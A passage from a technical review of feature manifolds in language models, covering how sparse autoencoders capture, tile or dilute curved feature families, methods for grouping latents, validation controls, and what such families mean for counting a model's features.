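The circle for clock times is only slightly better than one fitted to shuffled times. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap is even smaller (1.04 against 0.98). The other shapes clearly beat their shuffled versions, but the result for logarithmic lines calls for caution because the labels in the test set were spaced roughly logarithmically.

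The paper's original title called the method "automatic feature manifold discovery". The method automates the comparison, but the researcher still has to supply the labels and the candidate shapes. Some shapes are also impossible to tell apart. When the task only required sorting dates into warm and cold months, almost every shape fitted the two groups of labels equally well.

Elsewhere, the best shape often tied with the next two or three under cross-validation. Tiblias and colleagues separated them by resampling the data 500 times. The resampling shows that the ranking is stable, but the differences in fit can still be small.

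The best-fitting shape can also change with the question. At the last token of the prompt, calendar dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first, but clusters when it was who did it in a particular season. So failing to find a circle with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks one.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Searches without labels often start with an SAE's dictionary, so their success depends on how the SAE divides up a family. Bhalla and colleagues studied this for manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold present. An ordinary one-dimensional feature is the special case of a straight ray.

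An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. If the manifold spans k dimensions, the group S may contain at most k latents, and

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

must hold for every point x on the manifold. The sum covers the latents in S, zᵢ(x) is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is its direction and ε is the allowed error. A helix that spans three dimensions would need three latents, and their activities would change smoothly along it.

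With a larger dictionary, the SAE can instead tile the manifold with latents that each cover only part of it. In the cleanest form of tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, the latents' ranges barely overlap. Dilution mixes capture and tiling. Several partly redundant latents are active at each point, the active set changes along the manifold, and no small group of latents can reconstruct the whole shape.

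| Regime | Size of the group | Activity within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k latents | All active together |
| Shattering | Many more than k | Mostly one at a time |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Overlapping subsets |

### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional flat space, and the dictionary must contain k latents whose directions span exactly that space. The SAE must also reconstruct the manifold accurately. Finally, no two dictionary directions may be too similar: the largest inner product between them, ignoring its sign, must satisfy

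μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The limit on similarity ensures that no other small set of latents can produce nearly the same points. An accurate and sparse reconstruction must therefore use the k latents that span the space, and the error in those latents is at most a constant times the reconstruction error.

These conditions are strict. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Ten latents spaced evenly around a circle would be 36 degrees apart, and neighbours would have an inner product of 0.81, so a dictionary that tiles the circle this way breaks the condition. The theorem also assumes that the right k latents exist, which is much of what one would want to show.

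It also applies to an idealised decoder rather than the trained SAE. The idealised decoder chooses latents one at a time, always taking the one that best matches what remains, whereas an SAE computes all its latents in one step. It can also subtract a direction, but an SAE's latents are never negative. Two non-negative latents can only produce points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle around the origin needs at least three latents unless a constant offset moves the circle into the wedge.

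To see what trained SAEs do, the researchers built artificial data from 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds came in eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Each test point was a sum of points from four of the manifolds. The researchers trained nine SAEs, each with 512 latents, and allowed between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

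For each manifold, researchers selected the latents whose directions best explained it and measured how well those latents alone could reconstruct it. The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, the SAE showed dilution.

The peak at four is hard to interpret as full capture, because the eight shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once would take about ten active latents. In a separate analysis of which latents belonged together, the groups were clearest with 8 to 16.

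### What real SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They compared the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

None of the five SAE types achieved compact capture on average. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is consistent with dilution. But the published curve averages over manifolds and SAE types, so individual cases of capture could be missed.

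In most SAEs, some latents for years represented the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A single year therefore activates several latents with different roles. This resembles the number circles, where one circle gives the last digit and others help determine the rest of the number.

For days of the week, the researchers found latents that each respond most strongly to one day. They interpret this as a fragmented manifold, but we would also expect it if the days are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues argue. In that case, one latent per day would be an accurate description, and calling it fragmented would assume that the days form a continuous ring.

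Individual latents matched poorly between different SAEs, but the match was much closer when the researchers compared only the activity on a particular manifold. A family may therefore be easier to reproduce than any one of its latents.

### Grouping latents by their activity

If a family is spread over many latents, a search has to put them back together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

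p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum covers all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For two latents with no other influences, a coupling of 0.5 makes them e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be in the same state as in different ones.

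Couplings have an advantage over simple correlations because they account for the other latents. Suppose latents A and B are both active mainly when C is active, but have no other connection. A and B will be correlated, but their coupling will be close to zero because the Ising model already accounts for C. If the Ising model is correct, the coupling between two latents is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others.

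The search has three steps:

1. Fit the couplings to data on which latents are active.
2. Divide the latents into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
3. Check with PCA that the activity in each group has only a few main dimensions.

Capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by the average sign of its couplings, but the boundary between shattering and dilution depends on a threshold. For example, if ten latents lie along an open curve, like those for character counts in Claude, and only neighbours have positive couplings, then 9 couplings are positive and 36 are negative, and the average sign is −0.6. This orderly tiling would be classified as shattering with a threshold of 0.5 but as dilution with a threshold of 0.7.

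On an SAE with 32,768 latents, the search found groups the researchers already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The researchers present the new group as a hypothesis and did not test whether the model uses it.

A strongly coupled group is not necessarily a family. Features can exclude each other because they never apply to the same token, even if no transformation relates them. The limit on how many latents can be active at once may also cause some exclusion. The search does not account for how strongly each latent is active, which matters when two overlapping latents encode a position through their relative strengths.

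### Why similar directions are not enough

Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can't work in general, because latents that capture a manifold together may be perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of it may point in very different directions.

A clustering method can join all the latents on a circle of seven days by linking each day to its neighbours. If the dictionary lacks a clear latent for Tuesday or Thursday, some of those links disappear.

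To compare five measures of similarity, the researchers took the three best latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure put the nine latents into the right groups. Ising couplings and the probability of being active together separated the groups most clearly, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed.

The comparison is small, and it keeps only three latents per concept. This can remove the neighbours that would link them, which makes clustering by direction harder than usual. The result shows that clustering by direction can fail, but it doesn't explain away the circles that Engels and colleagues found.

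### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, changed the latents themselves so that groups of them can describe curved shapes. An ordinary latent takes one linear reading of an activation and sets negative values to zero. A bilinear latent multiplies two readings:

fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x).

The sum of such latents is a quadratic function of the activation. For example, one latent could compute x₁² and another x₂². Their sum is the squared distance from the origin in the x₁, x₂ plane, which is the same everywhere on a circle centred there, so the two latents together can pick out a circle that neither could alone.

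The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in x. In the version for finding manifolds, its latents also pass through a smaller layer, which encourages it to combine related ones. The weights of that layer show which latents interact. For each candidate, Dooms and Gauderis combined the ten latents with the strongest interactions into one quadratic function, then found the three directions in which this function was strongest.

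They could therefore choose the subspace from the weights alone and use activations only to see what it contained. This avoids one weakness of PCA, whose directions depend on which prompts the researcher collected.

About 50 candidates were inspected in layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. Most concepts appeared to be linear, though roughly half the candidates had some additional nonlinear structure. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. Other examples, such as verb negation, looked like ordinary directions.

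The results are preliminary. Dooms and Gauderis selected the most interesting plots and left it to future work to test whether the model uses the shapes. A three-dimensional view could also miss a structure with more dimensions, such as the six-dimensional curve for character counts. Autoencoders trained from different random starting values were over 99% similar, but this was measured on the basic version without the smaller layer, so it doesn't directly show that the groups are stable.

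### Testing the fit

None of these searches checks for a transformation between members, so a promising shape still needs further tests. Shuffling the labels shows whether the fitting procedure can produce the result by itself, but not what examples with the same real label have in common. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probes with shuffled labels scored about 50% at every layer, but a probe that only recognised certain words would beat that baseline too.

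Shuffling can also change more than the labels' meaning. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of evidence about how models explain themselves, found that its shuffled training data connected the answer options more densely than the real data did. The paper also compared its main direction with random ones that had the same pattern of variation as real activations. These are a stricter baseline for interventions than completely random directions, which the model may hardly use.

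To test whether a shape predicts anything new, researchers can leave some members of the family out of the fit. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) did this for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from eight principal components to positions in the sky, leaving out one object each time and predicting its position. The map worked in six of seven models. In the best cases, it explained 65 to 85% of the variation, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees.

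They also tested a flat map of the sky as an alternative. A flat map has a cut where its left and right edges meet, and the activations showed no sign of one. The test has a small weakness, because some objects left out of the fit were closely related to objects kept in it. For example, the fit still included the constellation Andromeda when the Andromeda Galaxy was left out.

The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly. A model can therefore give accurate positions even when this method doesn't find a clear sphere.

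Comparing a trained model with an untrained one would show how much of a result comes from the input alone. Mistral 7B, for example, has a separate token for each digit. Even with random weights, it would give each digit a different vector, and a linear probe could probably map these ten vectors onto a circle. Leaving entire numbers out of the probe's training data wouldn't prevent this, because the remaining numbers contain the same ten digits. None of the language model experiments described so far included this comparison.

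### Ordinary text and different layers

A family that appears only with carefully chosen prompts may have little to do with how the model usually works. Berdnikov and Liokumovich got their clearest results from prompts about which objects are close together in the sky. With general prompts about the same objects, the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components.

Ordinary text can also make a real family look less distinct than it is. In Gupta and colleagues' web extracts, the groups for different days of the week overlapped until the researchers subtracted the shift that each context caused in all seven days. A test on natural text therefore needs to separate the effect of the concept from that of the surrounding words.

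The layer at which researchers intervene also matters. Gupta and colleagues found steps after early interventions, but late interventions alone would have made the weekdays look like a continuous ring. The steps grew sharper as the change passed through the network, so they didn't arise only at the output.

If an intervention at one token in a late layer has little effect, that doesn't show that the model never used the information there. Tiblias and colleagues found that noise had less effect in later layers, so they added it to the first layer. They suggest that the model had already copied the information to other tokens by the later layers.

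The table shows how the main cases did on these controls. A dash means that no experiment described so far included the control.

| Family | Shuffled or mismatched labels | Members left out | Ordinary inputs | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | — | — | Passed on photographs | — |
| Weekdays | Calendar order confirmed by shortest route | — | Seven clusters after removing context | Whole days pass; ring fails in early layers |
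| Calendar dates | Passed | New sentences only | — | Noise has most effect in first layer |
| Stars | Passed in Mistral Large 2 | Passed in six of seven models | Weak with general prompts | — |
| Numbers | Passed | Passed | Passed with wave-based probes | Passed for addition |
| Languages | Passed for a rotation | Passed for a rotation | Passed on translated text | Passed for shared concepts |
| Word analogies | — | Mixed results | — | — |
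| Character counts | — | — | Passed on wrapped prose | Passed in early layers |

Numbers have passed the widest range of tests, but not all in the same model. The shuffled and held-out fits come mainly from GPT-J, and the results for ordinary text come from other models. The language results also combine evidence for different arrangements, since the rotation tests check for similar geometry and the swaps check for shared features. For stars, Storan and colleagues ran the comparison with shuffled labels, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran the other two tests.

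Researchers have not yet run the held-out test on weekdays, although it would be simple. They could leave out each of the seven days in turn and compare the prediction errors with those obtained when the order of the days is shuffled.

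## What families do to the count of features

Because some features form families, the number of features in a language model depends on what we choose to count as one feature. For example, a circle of months can accurately be described as twelve features, one for each month, or as a single feature that takes twelve values.

### One family, several counts

Suppose a model represents the twelve months with twelve linearly independent vectors, which gives 12 directions. After subtracting their mean, the vectors span 11 dimensions, two for each of the five possible circles and one for the wave that alternates from month to month. If only the two largest circles matter, the count falls to 4, and if only the largest matters, it falls to 2.

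The table adds two other families. For the months, the number of dimensions depends on which differences we keep.

| Family | Members | Dimensions | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 12 | 11, 4 or 2 | 1 |
| Numbers from 0 to 99 on the helix | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Character counts from 1 to 150 | 150 | 6 | 1 |

The helix has eight dimensions rather than nine because one of its coordinates is always zero. We could also count the helix as five parts: a line, a direction that separates odd from even, and three circles. The figure of six dimensions for character counts depends on a cutoff, and a stricter cutoff would give a higher number.

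The number of dimensions a family takes up can also change with the width of the network. When Prieto and colleagues widened their autoencoder, the vectors for the months became perpendicular at a width where those for Roman numerals still had an ordered structure. The months therefore took up twelve dimensions in a wide network and fewer in a narrow one, although the text was the same.

Languages produce the largest differences in the count. A model with separate copies of 10,000 concepts in each of 20 languages has 200,000 features, while a model with shared concepts and one feature for each language has 10,020. If the copies differ only by a constant offset, the activations are the same either way and don't show which count is right. In the experiments that favour shared concepts in large models, researchers changed features and observed the output.

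According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a model can store can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as only a few features are active at once. This is a limit on storage, so we can infer little from it about how many features a particular model has. The limit also depends on how we read the features back. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rarely active features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero can recover both almost perfectly, but any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

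### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Counting the latents in an SAE doesn't settle how many features a model has, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. Larger dictionaries also tend to split latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, which is replaced in larger SAEs by separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The paper argues that this kind of training can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so splitting isn't evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

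One possible correction is to give less weight to latents that are rarely used. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, let qᵢ be latent i's share of the total activity and calculate the number of "effective features" as

F = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ).

Seven equally active latents give F = 7, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. In small artificial networks, F had a correlation of 0.94 with the known right answer. With suitable regularisation, it also levelled off as dictionaries grew.

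This correction reduces the influence of rare latents but doesn't group related latents into families. Seven latents for the days of the week count as seven effective features, and if each one splits into three equally active latents, the count rises to 21.

### How a manifold could absorb latents

An SAE can also use extra latents to tile a manifold more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out how this could affect the number of features an SAE finds.

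They treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among the model's features. Feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties then add up feature by feature, so the average loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N,

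where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on feature i when it has n latents.

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough to reconstruct each feature. The best allocation of N latents then gives one to each of the N most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found.

On a manifold, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. To model this, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it, and that feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), where i = 1 is the most common feature.

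In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the total loss. The last latent given to each feature must therefore save the same amount, which is βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β). Setting this equal to a constant gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

We can write this as nᵢ = κi^−γ. The SAE stops finding features when nᵢ falls to about one latent, so if it finds D features, κ = D^γ. The total number of latents is then

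N = κ Σ i^−γ,

where the sum runs from 1 to D. The result depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is greater than α, then γ is less than 1 and the sum grows as D^(1−γ). This makes N proportional to D^γ × D^(1−γ) = D, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found.
- If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a fixed value. This makes κ proportional to N, so D grows only as N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

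For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. Most of the new latents tile common manifolds more finely.

A single manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in a setting in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was either on or off, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

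We can check this result by hand. In units of the most common feature's frequency, the last of n latents on the manifold reduces the loss by βn^−(1+β), while finding feature i reduces it by i^−1.5. If β is 0.05 and n is close to 100 million, the two reductions are equal when i is about 2.9 million.

### Whether real SAEs do this

Michaud and colleagues say they don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments give reason to doubt it. The loss on a manifold kept falling only when all its points were the same distance from the centre. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

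The second case seems more realistic because real features usually vary in strength, as the cone-like shape of the weekday circles suggests. But the shapes in these cases were artificial, and real SAEs may use more than two latents per dimension.

The attempt to estimate α is less helpful. In two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, latent frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which the paper takes to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. However, if frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), these slopes give α values of −0.26 and −0.43, which would put the SAEs in the harmless case. I wouldn't rely on either estimate, because tiling would flatten the slope by dividing a common feature's activity among many rarer latents.

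Another way to look for tiling is to compare each latent with its nearest neighbour, since latents packed tightly along a curve should have very similar directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one the researchers examined, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for InceptionV1, though they could be duplicates. The test could also miss a manifold with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can fit without being nearly identical.

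The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best real test so far. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that the latents in each divided the curve into very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor, because the count can't go below zero. They conclude that the runaway tiling described by Michaud and colleagues doesn't occur here. There are also only ten latents, fewer than the twelve that two for each of the six dimensions would allow.

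The number of latents can still grow. Three latents were active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, one responded mainly on long lines, and one responded mainly near the end of the line. The dictionary had split the same stretch of the curve by a second property. This evidence comes from one family in one model, and an open curve with a clear starting point may be easier to divide consistently than a closed ring.

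### Different seeds, different latents

Even two dictionaries of the same size may not contain the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and decoder directions. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 latents.

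Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were clearly interpretable, so each SAE had missed some interpretable latents that another found. The SAEs overlapped less as their dictionaries grew, whereas we would expect more overlap if larger dictionaries were approaching one true list of features.

Training SAEs on more data makes their latents more reproducible, but not enough to yield a single list of features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE at much smaller sample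 sizes, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents become reproducible.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge, but only if all the best solutions contain the same latents. A uniform ring doesn't meet this condition. If ten latents tile the ring, turning all ten by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, and no amount of data can make one better than the other. If the activations instead lie at seven separate points, those points can fix the latents' directions.

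This suggests that the subspace may be reproducible even when the latents aren't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

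The researchers found that the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE described the unstable latents in other SAEs almost as well. They also built an artificial dataset with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs.

In the artificial data, a shared plane is enough to make latents unstable. It is less clear that this explains GPT-2, where the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a weekday circle's plane. Most unstable latents also responded to rare details of spelling and punctuation, and removing them did little damage to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

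### Counting parts of the weights

The count may be more stable if we decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A second network learned which pieces the model needs for each token.

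Training also requires the model to keep working when any combination of the unneeded pieces is switched on or off. This discourages splitting one general piece into many narrow ones, each for a different context, because switching on several narrow pieces in the wrong context would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

When the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original 38,912, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which replace the MLP layers with sparse latents, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

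To check that the transcoders were splitting latents rather than finding new ones, Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many latents in a smaller dictionary had more than one close match in a larger one. The share was 57% when one kind of transcoder grew from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, but only 2.7% between the smallest and largest decompositions of the weights.

But the method can find different pieces each time even if the total is stable. The next table shows the average cosine similarity between each piece or latent and its closest match in a run with a different seed.

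| Method | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight pieces, directions read | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, directions written | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

The transcoders with the usual training were therefore more consistent across seeds, although they split more. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. The number of pieces also isn't the number of features in the activations, because the model may need several pieces to read or write one multi-dimensional feature.

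### Description length

We can measure how much information it takes to describe the model's activations or weights, instead of counting parts. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this idea to SAEs and suggests that it could help limit unwanted splitting. Naming each active latent takes one more bit when the dictionary doubles in size, so a larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it saves more bits than that elsewhere.

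Families can shorten the dictionary of features. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, writing down twelve separate month vectors takes 49,152 numbers. A circle takes 12,288, for its centre and two axes, because the months' angles follow from the calendar and don't need to be stored. The description of each activation doesn't get shorter, since it still has to specify which month is present.

The same calculation helps with the example of 10,000 concepts in 20 languages, again in 4,096 dimensions.

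| Description | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Separate vector for every concept in every language | 819 million |
| One set of concepts and a rotation for each other language | 200 million |
| One set of concepts and an offset for each language | 41 million |

These figures assume that each description fits perfectly. If the real activations depart from a constant offset, we have to count the corrections as part of the description or accept some error. Comparing the descriptions at a stated level of accuracy is therefore more informative than choosing between 200,000 features and 10,020.

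The answer also depends on what the description may contain. Bushnaq and colleagues group their weight pieces by charging log₂k bits each time the model uses one of k groups, plus a cost of w for each piece in the group. For two equally common pieces, merging them shortens the description approximately when

w < (c/(1 − c)) × ½log₂k,

where c is the probability that the model needs one piece when it needs the other. With 1,024 groups, the limit is 5 if the pieces occur together half the time and 45 if they do so 90% of the time. Choosing w = 10 would merge only the second pair, so the number of groups depends on w.

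This rule would never merge separate pieces for Monday and Tuesday if the model only needs one at a time, because c would be zero. The rule also cannot describe one piece as a rotated copy of another. A family can improve a description only if the description allows the transformation that connects the family's members.

### Choosing a unit

Latents are most useful for exploring a model, because researchers can read the examples that activate each one. They can also reveal families that nobody suspected. But the number of latents is mainly a property of the dictionary, so researchers shouldn't report it as the model's number of features.

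Irreducible subspaces are better for experiments on what the model uses. A weekday circle occupies one plane whether an SAE covers it with two latents or twenty, and researchers can edit the activation within that plane. But what counts as an irreducible subspace depends on the inputs. Latitude and longitude vary independently across the world, but in texts about towns along one road, each would largely determine the other, and they could count as a single irreducible feature.

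Counting subspaces also treats the members of some families as unrelated features. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 are separate neurons, so they could count as ten irreducible subspaces but only one family. Families are the better unit for explaining why the ten detectors have similar connections, or for predicting a member that a search has missed.

The number of families depends on which transformations we allow. For example, English and French have fourteen words for the days of the week. If we allow only shifts by a day, these words form two families of seven. If we allow only translation, they form seven families of two, such as "Monday" and *lundi*. If we allow both, all fourteen form one family.

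Description length is a way to compare all these accounts, including ones that mix families with individual features. It is less useful for deciding what to change in an experiment, because a short description may not match the parts the model uses.

### Claims that a list is complete

The choice of unit matters most for claims that all of a model's features have been found. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that SAEs could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might make it possible to check that a model will never lie. Their results are strong evidence that one dictionary can't support such a claim, since training with another seed would produce understandable latents that the first dictionary lacks.

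Perfect reconstruction wouldn't justify the claim either. Any 4,096 perpendicular directions can rebuild every activation in a model with 4,096 dimensions, but listing them explains nothing. Likewise, a list of subspaces can cover the whole space without being complete in a useful sense.

A family can reveal gaps in a list of features. If a dictionary has latents for six days of the week, the shift from one day to the next shows which day is missing and roughly where to look for its latent. This shift gives no information about families that the search missed entirely.

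Decomposing the weights comes closer to accounting for everything, because Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder that makes the pieces sum exactly to the original weights. The method may still misidentify which pieces matter. When they searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces, 20 search steps produced a moderate change in the model's predictions (a divergence of 0.83), and 160 steps produced a divergence of 25.3.

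Similarly, finding a short description doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. Researchers can be more confident in the narrower claim that certain subspaces account for a particular behaviour, on a stated set of inputs and within a stated error. A claim that a model never lies would need much more evidence, because it would have to cover inputs that nobody has tested.
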